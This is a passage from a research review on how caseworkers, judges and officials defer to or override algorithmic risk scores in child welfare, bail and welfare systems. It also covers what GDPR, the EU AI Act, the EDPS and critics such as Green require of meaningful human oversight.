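Haim and Vaithianathan separately tested the coloured labels that accompany each score. They compared reports just below and just above the points where the label changes, since the families on either side should be nearly alike. Teams kept more reports open when the label changed from orange ("high") to red ("very high"). Unexpectedly, they kept fewer open when it changed from "very low" to "low", and the other two changes made no difference. Because the results are mixed, the increase at red is only weak evidence that a label can influence staff beyond the risk it represents.

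The tool predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did, and Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider making an investigation the default for high scores. But the teams, like those in the Colorado trial, were judging a new allegation that the tool did not take into account, rather than trying to predict removals. Stapleton and colleagues likewise argue that judging Allegheny staff by the tool's target means scoring them on something they are not trying to predict.

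### Results across many counties

A result from one county may depend on that county's rules and staff. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise a 2024 study by Eiermann that used data from 121 counties across the country. It found that predictive tools had no clear effect on later maltreatment. Racial gaps in intervention narrowed, but interventions in poor families may have increased. Haim and Vaithianathan also describe a 2022 study of a single state by Parker and colleagues, in which tools led to more investigations of poorer families in some counties and to smaller gaps in others. Both studies concerned tools that staff used after the hotline decision, so they do not test hotline screening.

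*Routinized Deference* (2025) uses national records from 2010 to 2023 to measure what changed when counties adopted a screening tool. The number of investigations did not increase, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15%, and the average investigation took about seven days longer. The share fell only for reports from professionals, which are usually the most likely to be confirmed. The paper's explanation is that staff under pressure defer to the tool and stop analysing cases themselves.

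The records contain no measure of how carefully anyone analysed a case, so deference is only one possible explanation. In the county with morning scores, for example, a family on the assessment track may never receive an official finding, so a tool that moved more families to that track could lower the number of confirmed cases even if staff considered every report carefully. Deference at the hotline also would not obviously lengthen investigations, since other workers usually carry them out.

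In Allegheny County, by contrast, the share of investigations that led to services or reopened a case rose from 25% before the tool was introduced to 33% afterwards, according to Fogliato and colleagues. An average across many counties can fall while one of them improves, so neither result disproves the other. The difference is a reason not to assume that a tool will have the same effect everywhere.

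### Judges who override an algorithm

Outcomes are better measured in bail cases, because courts soon learn whether a defendant released before trial missed a hearing or was arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better.

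This is the most direct evidence that experts' discretion does not generally correct a system's errors. It is also a reason not to treat all experts alike, because an agency that bars everyone from overriding the system loses its best reviewers' corrections, while one that gives everyone the same freedom keeps the other reviewers' mistakes. An agency could in principle measure each reviewer's overrides and give more freedom to those who improve on the system. That requires many cases with known outcomes for each reviewer, which a busy court may have but a child protection hotline usually does not.

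Allegheny's screeners may have looked better than most bail judges because their task was different. Many of the tool's errors came from missing facts that a screener could find by opening a file. A judge who overrides a working algorithm has to forecast a stranger's behaviour better than a model fitted to thousands of earlier cases. People may be fairly good at noticing that a system has the wrong information but poor at improving on its predictions when the information is right. The researchers also tested the two groups differently, comparing bail judges' overrides with what defendants later did, but the screeners' decisions only with a corrected score or another worker's decision to provide services.

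Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky found that overrides can widen a racial gap. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary, the gap in incarceration grew after judges received risk scores because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny, where records showed no such difference in how readily screeners followed scores, the same kind of discretion narrowed a racial gap.

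Early simulations suggested that courts could jail far fewer people by following risk scores, but real courts rarely achieved such reductions. Several researchers, including Stevenson and Doleac in their study of sentencing, found results that fell short of early hopes. Fogliato and colleagues attribute part of the gap to wide variation in how far judges comply with the scores. A simulation in which every judge follows the score cannot predict what will happen when each judge decides how much to use it.

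### Unrecorded reasons and missing outcomes

Experts often override a score because of something that nobody recorded. A supervisor may close a high-scoring report because the caller mentioned that a violent parent had moved away. If the child then does well, a comparison with investigated families that had the same score will partly reflect the parent's move, which happened before the supervisor's decision. Adjusting for the score, the allegation and the month cannot remove the effect of the move, because the move isn't in the data. The same problem can make good judgment look bad. Georgia State's advisers, for example, could look ineffective if they gave the most help to students with problems that the records didn't show.

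Missing outcomes, the selective labels problem again, are even harder to deal with. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 reports. Staff investigate 600, and 150 of those (25%) end in a removal. They override the tool and close the other 400, and in 20 of those cases (5%) the child enters foster care after a later call. The lower rate among the closed reports makes the overrides look excellent.

But those 20 are only the children whom somebody reported again, and the records don't show how many others were in danger. If a third of the children in danger are reported again, the true number is 60, or 15% of the 400 closed reports, and staff still did better than chance. If only a fifth are, the true number is 100, or 25%, and staff did no better than if they had chosen the 400 at random.

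Comparing strict and lenient officials can fill in some of the missing outcomes, but only if officials receive cases at random. Screeners in Allegheny do not appear to receive reports that way, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could only estimate a range for how much more likely the county was to investigate Black children than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The gap was between 8.8 and 10.5 percentage points before the county introduced the tool and between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterwards.

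Before-and-after studies don't require judging individual overrides, but other changes at the time can look like effects of the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for this by looking at reports that the law requires the county to investigate, which the tool could not affect. Investigations that did not lead to foster care became slightly more common among these reports but rarer among those that screeners judged with the tool. A general trend in removals is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. The check cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the default that came with it, or show how much of the improvement depended on the screeners' own judgment.

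## Transcripts and interviews with caseworkers

Agency records contain the score and the decision, but not the reasoning behind the decision. A few researchers have studied that reasoning by analysing recordings of screening meetings, sitting beside call screeners or interviewing caseworkers.

Eiermann and colleagues observed caseworkers most closely. During the Douglas County trial, they obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Research assistants transcribed and timed the discussions. The researchers then sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes twice and resolved any disagreements. Only some teams could see a score, and those teams were instructed to discuss the report first, then look at the score and make a final decision.

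Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. The evidence was usually ambiguous, for example because callers left out important details or were in the middle of a divorce. A second opinion should be particularly useful in such cases.

### Attention to extreme scores

When a score supported the team's decision, caseworkers remarked on the match and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned a score it agreed with. A team that had made the same mistake as the model would therefore have been unlikely to notice it.

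Teams generally ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team that was unsure whether to investigate looked up the score, saw an 8 and found it no help. A caseworker on another case called 12 "a very neutral number". *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that Allegheny's screeners had the same difficulty with scores of about 10 to 14.

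In Douglas County, a score of 8 meant a chance of removal below 5%, compared with 35% for a score of 20. The screen displayed these percentages, but teams discussed only the score. They seem to have read 8 as "medium" because it is near the middle of a scale from 1 to 20, although most of the increase in risk comes near the top.

High scores changed the final decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and alerted the colleagues handling that case. Both changes led to more scrutiny of the family, as one would expect if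 caseworkers worry most about missing a child in danger.

### Reasons for rejecting a score

Teams discussed a score most when it surprised them, but they usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, learned that it was 15 and replied, "I'm gonna stick with 8."

Caseworkers argued that the tool relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular risks such as alcohol, or lacked context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind the score. Another team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. The tool also had no information about the new step-parent the child was living with part of the time.

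These are good examples of relevant information that a model may lack. But a caseworker can give a plausible reason for keeping a bad decision as easily as for keeping a good one, and the recordings do not include what later happened to the children. We therefore cannot tell from them whether the teams were right to reject the scores.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), and took this as confirmation that scores rarely led teams to reconsider. The test is too imprecise to support much, because within its margin of error, a ten-point higher score could have cut the odds of an investigation by about 60% or raised them by about 80%. The randomised trial, which found a modest effect, is better evidence.

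Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. They interviewed all 13 and watched staff make 21 recommendations or decisions with the tool. In one case they observed, a screener discounted a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have started a new life. A screener described another case in which staff overrode a high score that seemed to reflect the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff also described investigating a low-scoring report because they were worried about a relative who was visiting the child, which the tool could not take into account.

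These accounts help explain how Allegheny's screeners resisted the wrong scores the software fault produced. Screeners compared the score with what callers told them and asked what had caused the pattern in the records. The recalled cases are weaker evidence than the observed one, because people may remember the overrides they are proud of and forget the others.

Software that reads case notes could supply some of the missing context. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested this at a Canadian child welfare agency. Their tools could help track a family's progress towards agreed goals, but missed developments that took social-work training to recognise, and practitioners most wanted help with those. They used Llama 3.1, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current systems may do better.

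### Beliefs about how the model works

Allegheny County publishes detailed documents about its tool, but it told screeners little about the model so that they could not manipulate the score. One screener compared using the tool to "religious faith". To learn more, screeners tried to guess scores before running the tool, and sometimes left out a family member to see how the score changed.

They correctly believed that earlier reports and younger children raised the score. They also believed that more people in a report raised it, but additional children lowered it. A supervisor who discounted a large family's score because of this belief would have been correcting a fault that did not exist. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score, then saw it rise after adding new allegations to a case.

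Withholding information did not remove the temptation to manipulate the score either. One worker correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score and was reluctant "to go super crazy on allegations" if this would raise it unfairly. Holding back in this way could make the current score less accurate and leave misleading data for the next version of the model.

Douglas County gave its caseworkers three hours of compulsory training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant. One thought a score was low because the parent had only one drink-driving charge, although the model did not use parents' criminal records. A short list of what the model leaves out, displayed beside the score, might have helped more than further training.

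### Pressure to agree in Allegheny

Allegheny's staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk default. The staff knew of no official limit, but felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they had agreed with a high score against their own judgment. One supervisor did not want to be "accused of not using the tool".

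Staff also disliked having to write a reason for each override, and some saw no point in using the same form to report problems with a score. Managers tended to reply by explaining why the score was right. Workers said they now discussed the tool's faults less often and disagreed with it less. If that is true, a falling override rate could mean that staff had given up objecting without coming to trust the tool more.

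One supervisor also faced the opposite pressure, to close reports. Investigators, who never see the score, complained to the supervisor about cases that seemed not to need a visit. The researchers watched the supervisor close a report with a score of 13, partly to avoid adding to investigators' work.

Many workers also objected to what the tool predicts. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, not whether a court would remove the child within two years. One pointed out that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove children. Others accepted the long-term view but did not know how to combine it with their own.

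*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's Department of Human Services, says that supervisors regularly override the defaults. This is compatible with the workers' account, since supervisors can override many defaults and still accept others they think are wrong.

### Advice as leverage in Danish job centres

Caseworkers may also welcome a system's advice because it strengthens their position with other people. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop with 35 to 40 Danish caseworkers, about ten of whom had worked in job centres. The participants discussed an invented 40-year-old job seeker with arthritis and early signs of depression, then voted on whether an algorithm should make four decisions about her, advise on them, or do neither.

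| Decision | Algorithm decides | Algorithm advises | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Start with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move her to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Caseworkers thought an algorithm's support could help them persuade managers to pay for medical records, or persuade a client that an internship was suitable. An official who uses advice this way has a reason to follow it regardless of its accuracy. Clients would also find it harder to argue with a recommendation that seems to come from thousands of similar cases.

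Flügge and colleagues then interviewed job-centre staff and observed six meetings with clients. Requesting medical records, which had seemed simple to automate, turned out to need careful timing. A client might see the request as a sign of distrust, and someone leaving a psychiatric hospital might not have a diagnosis yet. The votes therefore measure caseworkers' opinions of an imagined system in a simplified case, and the interviews suggest that caseworkers underestimated how much judgment their work required.

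One interview also showed that the centres' records can mislead anyone who trains a model on them. A caseworker had registered a woman as being on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment for cannabis use, although her drug use was not grounds for an exemption under the rules. A developer who took the entry literally would misunderstand why she had stopped applying for jobs.

Some participants feared that busy caseworkers, who may have up to 50 clients, would accept easy answers and lose their skills. One compared this to people who rely on satellite navigation and get lost without it. These fears were predictions about future systems.

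### Conditions for deference and resistance

The child welfare studies contain more direct evidence for some of the conditions that affect deference than for others.

| Condition | What researchers observed | What workers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two Allegheny supervisors made 14 decisions in 90 minutes | One screener followed the score more when in a hurry |
| Targets | No direct observation | Some agreed with high scores to avoid too many overrides |
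| Fear of blame | A Douglas team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score" | Staff feared that managers would accuse them of ignoring the tool |
| Defaults | An Allegheny screener felt bound by a high score that had no default attached | Written reasons for overrides were tedious |
| Feedback | No direct observation | Some stopped reporting problems after unhelpful replies |
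| Knowledge of inputs | Workers gave wrong explanations for scores | One would pay more attention to a score she understood |

Time pressure is a common explanation for deference, and *Routinized Deference* uses it to interpret national records, but none of these studies compared the same workers on busy and quiet days. The Allegheny supervisors made a decision about every six and a half minutes, which left little time to reread a long file, though a screener had already prepared each case.

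Targets and defaults have clearer implications for managers. Allegheny's staff regularly heard how often they departed from the tool, but rarely learned whether a departure had been right. An agency that reports only the departure rate gives staff a reason to agree with the tool without helping them decide when they should. A fairer report would include cases in which staff accepted a score that later looked wrong.

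Caseworkers who know little about the model can resist its scores because they seem arbitrary, but they can also defer to them because it is harder to argue against a score they cannot explain. Discussion with colleagues may make resistance easier. Douglas County's teams had to reach a consensus through a familiar procedure, and Eiermann and colleagues suggest that this discouraged them from simply following the score.

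*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a statistical study of Allegheny's hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely. But it found no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for wrong scores.

### Limits of self-report and agreement with the statistics

Workers do not always know how a score affects their decisions. An Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the tool had never changed any of the screener's recommendations. The researchers then watched the same screener plan to recommend closing a report, see a high score, and recommend an investigation instead. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was too low to trigger the default.

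Interviews may therefore underestimate deference. Snow (2021) interviewed frontline officials and found that most combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgment, while some ignored it and few deferred to it. Officials have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way. Estimates from memory can also be too high. One Allegheny screener thought that following every score would require at least 50% more caseworkers, but the figures from Stapleton and colleagues in the previous section imply only about 25% more investigations.

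Recordings don't rely on caseworkers' memories, but a caseworker may still change their mind without saying so. People may also behave differently on camera, and one caseworker remarked that the researchers were watching them. The Douglas recordings come from a single county in the tool's early days, and the county has since updated the tool.

Small studies like these can show that something happens and suggest why, but not how often. If one in ten screeners at a large agency routinely deferred to the score, a researcher who interviewed 13 screeners chosen at random would have about a one-in-four chance of meeting none who did.

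The results partly agree with the trials. Teams in Douglas County paid most attention to extreme scores, and in Baron and colleagues' Northampton trial, access to the score changed decisions mainly for the highest-risk children. Decisions rarely changed in the recordings, which also fits the modest effect in the Douglas trial. However, Haim and Vaithianathan reported effects that appeared among low-risk reports and faded with time, whereas Allegheny's workers believed they had become more likely to agree with the score.

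Counting changed decisions can also miss a benefit like the one Grimon and Mills found, which may have come from a change in how teams discussed cases. Douglas County's teams saw the score only after their main discussion, so it could not change that discussion.

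## Documented failures of human review and what the law requires

Inquiries, audits and court cases usually begin after something has gone wrong. They often describe what a reviewer could see and do in practice, which agencies rarely specify when they promise human involvement.

### Officials who were formally in charge

In three European systems, an official had the final say on each case.

| System | What the official saw | What the official could change | What officials did change |
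|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | A high-risk case, without reasons | The decision on the claim | Unknown |
| Polish profiling of job seekers | A category and the answers behind it | The category, with a written reason | 0.58% of categories |
| Spain's VioGén police tool | A risk level based on a questionnaire | The level, by raising it | About 5% of levels |

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefits, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official was not told why an application had scored highly. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input, so the official could re-examine a claim without knowing that nationality had helped to select it. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that parents could have to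 repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, so even an official who followed the rules exactly could do serious harm.

Poland's tool was a simple points system based on the answers to 24 questions, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018). Eight answers came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The total placed each job seeker in one of three profiles. About a third fell into the lowest profile, and most of them were offered no help.

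Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. If one profile in ten was wrong, they corrected at most about 6% of the errors. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and an on-screen warning said that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. That December, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

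The low override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they also shaped the result by choosing which answers to enter. The list of reasons for being out of work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. Job seekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal the profile. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, confirms that staff who were critical of the tool worked around it instead of openly overriding it.

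This hidden discretion may have helped some people and hurt others, and left no record that an auditor could check. The tool ended for other reasons. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019. By that time, 80% of job centres had said in an official evaluation that the system should change.

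In Spain, police officers use VioGén to assess the risk that a violent partner will attack again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a formula that turns answers about past assaults, the aggressor and the victim into a score, which officers can raise by hand. It cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the external audit mentioned earlier, gives the same figure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes Eticas' finding that officers raised the score even less often when they felt overworked.

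The 95% figure alone does not show how carefully officers checked the scores, and nobody has published the data needed to tell whether they raised the right ones. The figure also predates the current rules. According to the Spanish statistical bulletin *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026), a 2025 protocol set four risk levels, each with compulsory protection measures. An officer who accepts a level without thinking therefore also accepts its minimum protection.

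The victim is often best placed to notice a mistake, but Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their risk score. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that victims rarely knew what part the algorithm had played in their cases.

### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Although nominal review can achieve little, Australia's Robodebt scheme is a warning against dropping it. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. It made no predictions, but it shows what can happen when an agency stops checking cases.

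Robodebt's central fault was to spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the calculation would assign them A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when they earned nothing. This could produce a debt they did not owe.

Australia's Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, found that removing the human element at the outset was a key factor in the harm. The EDPS reports instead that staff remained formally responsible for validating the notices, but that notice targets led many to process them without proper review. The two accounts may describe different stages of the scheme. In either case, reviewers would have needed the authority to reject the averaging or the time to obtain payslips, because checking only the arithmetic would not have exposed the false debts.

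Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, notes that a single administrative decision put the system into use, but reversing that decision took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Courts can correct errors that nobody caught at the time, but often too late to help people who needed the money immediately.

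### Human decisions after a model has selected the cases

In 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is a benefit for people on a low income or out of work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the cases selected. That assurance does not cover the choice of who faces a review.

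Suppose that two groups of 10,000 claimants have the same error rate, 10%. A model selects 2,000 claims from group A and 500 from group B, and within each group its choice is no better than random. Staff then decide every selected claim correctly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors found | 200 | 50 |
| People reviewed whose claims were correct | 1,800 | 450 |
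| Share of all correct claims reviewed | 20% | 5% |

The staff made no mistakes, yet people in group A with correct claims were four times as likely to face a review. Staff see only the selected claims, so they cannot notice this disparity without figures for the whole population. If developers treated unreviewed claims as correct, group A would appear to contain four times as many errors, and a retrained model might select even more people from group A.

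The concern has some basis in the department's history. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK, earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The group also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, which suggests that for about four in five people reviewed, the review finds nothing wrong with their payments. That figure does not measure the new model's performance.

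The department says that reviews have saved £1.7 billion, that the trial will follow existing equality standards, and that it will consider alternatives if the model performs badly. It also says that some selection criteria must stay secret to prevent benefit fraud. Secrecy makes it harder for claimants to challenge their selection, so department staff or an independent auditor would need to compare how often the model selects different groups. Checking a random sample of unselected claims would show whether those groups differ in their error rates.

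### Why published failures cannot give a failure rate

To calculate how often human review fails, a researcher needs to know how many recommendations people reviewed, how many were wrong and how many of those errors the reviewers corrected. Scandals reveal only some of the errors that reviewers missed. Twenty published failures could come from 40 badly run systems or from 2,000 that mostly work well.

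The published cases are not a random sample either. When a counsellor corrects a wrong profile, journalists have nothing to investigate. Claimants rarely complain about errors in their favour, and people who do not know that a system scored them cannot challenge the score. The published record therefore omits some successes and some failures, and could make review look better or worse than it is. Governments can also withhold data. The Star reports that Spain has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and has refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

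Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) covers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions by governments and companies. People who challenged a decision won 102 of the 120 cases that had ended, but this does not mean that 85% of algorithmic decisions are unlawful. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart thinks selection explains much of this difference and warns that the cases show which problems become visible in court, not how common they are.

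### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and has several exceptions, including one for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidance that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. They thereby rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid the restriction by having a person approve each result.

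In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The case concerned a bank that refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied such a score. SCHUFA had argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

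The same reasoning could apply to a public agency's risk score, although the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The court did not say exactly how much influence is too much. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) is trying to give organisations practical tools for judging when human intervention is meaningful. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a comment that the scarcity of court precedents does not make this task easier.

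Regulators cannot tell from the override rate whether staff review a system's recommendations carefully, because careful and careless reviewers can override equally often. An agency that fears breaking Article 22 could tell staff to disagree more often, but this would make decisions less accurate if staff cannot tell which recommendations are wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing who may become a victim of crime.

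These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them for these uses until 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act may not cover systems like Poland's points system or Robodebt's income averaging, because it excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should require continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

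The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22. Under rules in force since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The UK now allows more fully automated decisions than the EU, but people can still contest them and ask for a person to intervene. In the Universal Credit trial, staff who decide whether a payment is correct will probably provide meaningful human involvement. It is less clear whether selecting a claim for review is significant enough to count as a decision under the Act.

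The US has no general federal law equivalent to Article 22. For federal agencies, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train the people who operate them and provide appropriate human oversight. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so adding a reviewer does not remove the duty to test it. The memorandum does not bind the counties that run child-abuse hotlines.

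### The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

In September 2025 the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight that offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation. Under its definitions, oversight is "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A reviewer's signature does not show that either condition is met.

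The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system must provide a way to intervene.
- The reviewer must have the relevant information.
- The reviewer must have real freedom to override the system.
- The reviewer must intend to reduce the risks to the people affected.

The Dutch officials lacked information, and counsellors in some Polish job centres were not free to override the system. The EDPS illustrates the last condition with Robodebt, where performance targets gave staff a goal other than protecting claimants.

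These conditions are necessary, but meeting them may not be enough. The staff in the Universal Credit example could meet all four and still fail to correct the biased selection. The EDPS accepts that human oversight cannot fix a fundamentally flawed system and says that agencies should reject some systems. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS would presume that the system is effectively making the decisions and require safeguards to match.

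Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", an approach based on the assumption that overseers may be biased, mistaken or too close to the organisation. An agency would have to justify its system in writing, involve several people in oversight and limit how long they serve. People harmed by a decision could go to court, and the agency would publish tests of how well its oversight works.

The EDPS calls for standard measures of oversight but does not supply them. It also states some of its practical advice more confidently than the evidence supports. For example, it recommends having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer, but doing so did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound experiment.

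### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The best-known critique of these rules predates most of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk tool, one of them Allegheny's. He found three approaches to human oversight.

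| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | A nominal human role is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms in harmful ways |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual components do not reliably improve decisions |

Green collected these documents through searches, so the numbers do not measure how common each approach is worldwide.

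Green first argues that people cannot do what the policies ask. Policymakers usually want a reviewer who can override the algorithm, understands it and considers all the other relevant information. He cites studies in which people overrode good advice and followed bad advice. Explanations sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after training. He also points out that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

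Green's second argument is that human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score serves no purpose if it is not allowed to change sentences and raises the concerns that troubled the court if it is.

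Oversight can also shift blame to frontline staff. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green replies that the chief and the companies had chosen to deploy a tool that, by the chief's estimate, was wrong 96% of the time. Even a perfect reviewer could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because the agency could point to the reviewer as proof that the system was safe.

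Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would shift the main burden from the reviewer to the agency without letting algorithms decide alone. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show in writing that its use is appropriate. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the case for an algorithm would be stronger where the decision needs little individual discretion and rigorous tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable.

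If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring it in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. One of his models is a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

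### Replies to Green

One objection is that Green overemphasises the limits of human thinking. *How Context Matters*, a later study of Poland's profiling tool, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology shaped how counsellors oversaw the tool. A counsellor with five minutes per interview and a manager who forbids changes would be a poor reviewer even without automation bias.

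If working conditions cause the failure, an agency may be able to fix it by giving reviewers more time, better information and protection from blame. The Polish evidence supports working conditions as a cause more strongly than it supports these remedies, since nobody tested whether counsellors with more time and freedom would have changed the right profiles. Green calls it an open question how far better training and design could improve oversight, but he doubts they could solve the problem completely.

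Field trials published since 2022 weaken the broadest version of Green's first argument, that human discretion does not improve outcomes. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, children suffered less harm when workers could see a score, although the workers did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. The result was only just statistically significant, but it came from experts deciding real cases, whereas much of Green's evidence came from laboratory experiments.

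The Colorado trial does not refute Green's narrower claim that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, because the workers had no recommended decision to override. The result fits another part of his article, where he had already named tools that support a decision without recommending one as a promising direction for research. The closest evidence on overrides is mixed. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while Allegheny's screeners resisted many wrong scores. Green knew of the first Allegheny study and treated it as an exception.

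The Colorado trial also exposes a weakness in Green's proposed laboratory tests, which leave out much of experts' local knowledge. Colorado's tool might have failed such a test and never reached the hotline. An agency could instead use laboratory tests to rule out tools that clearly mislead people, then run a small randomised trial before adopting a tool permanently. Green would by default keep human decision-making until an agency has evidence that an algorithm helps. But unaided officials also make harmful mistakes, and few agencies have had to prove that their existing procedures work.

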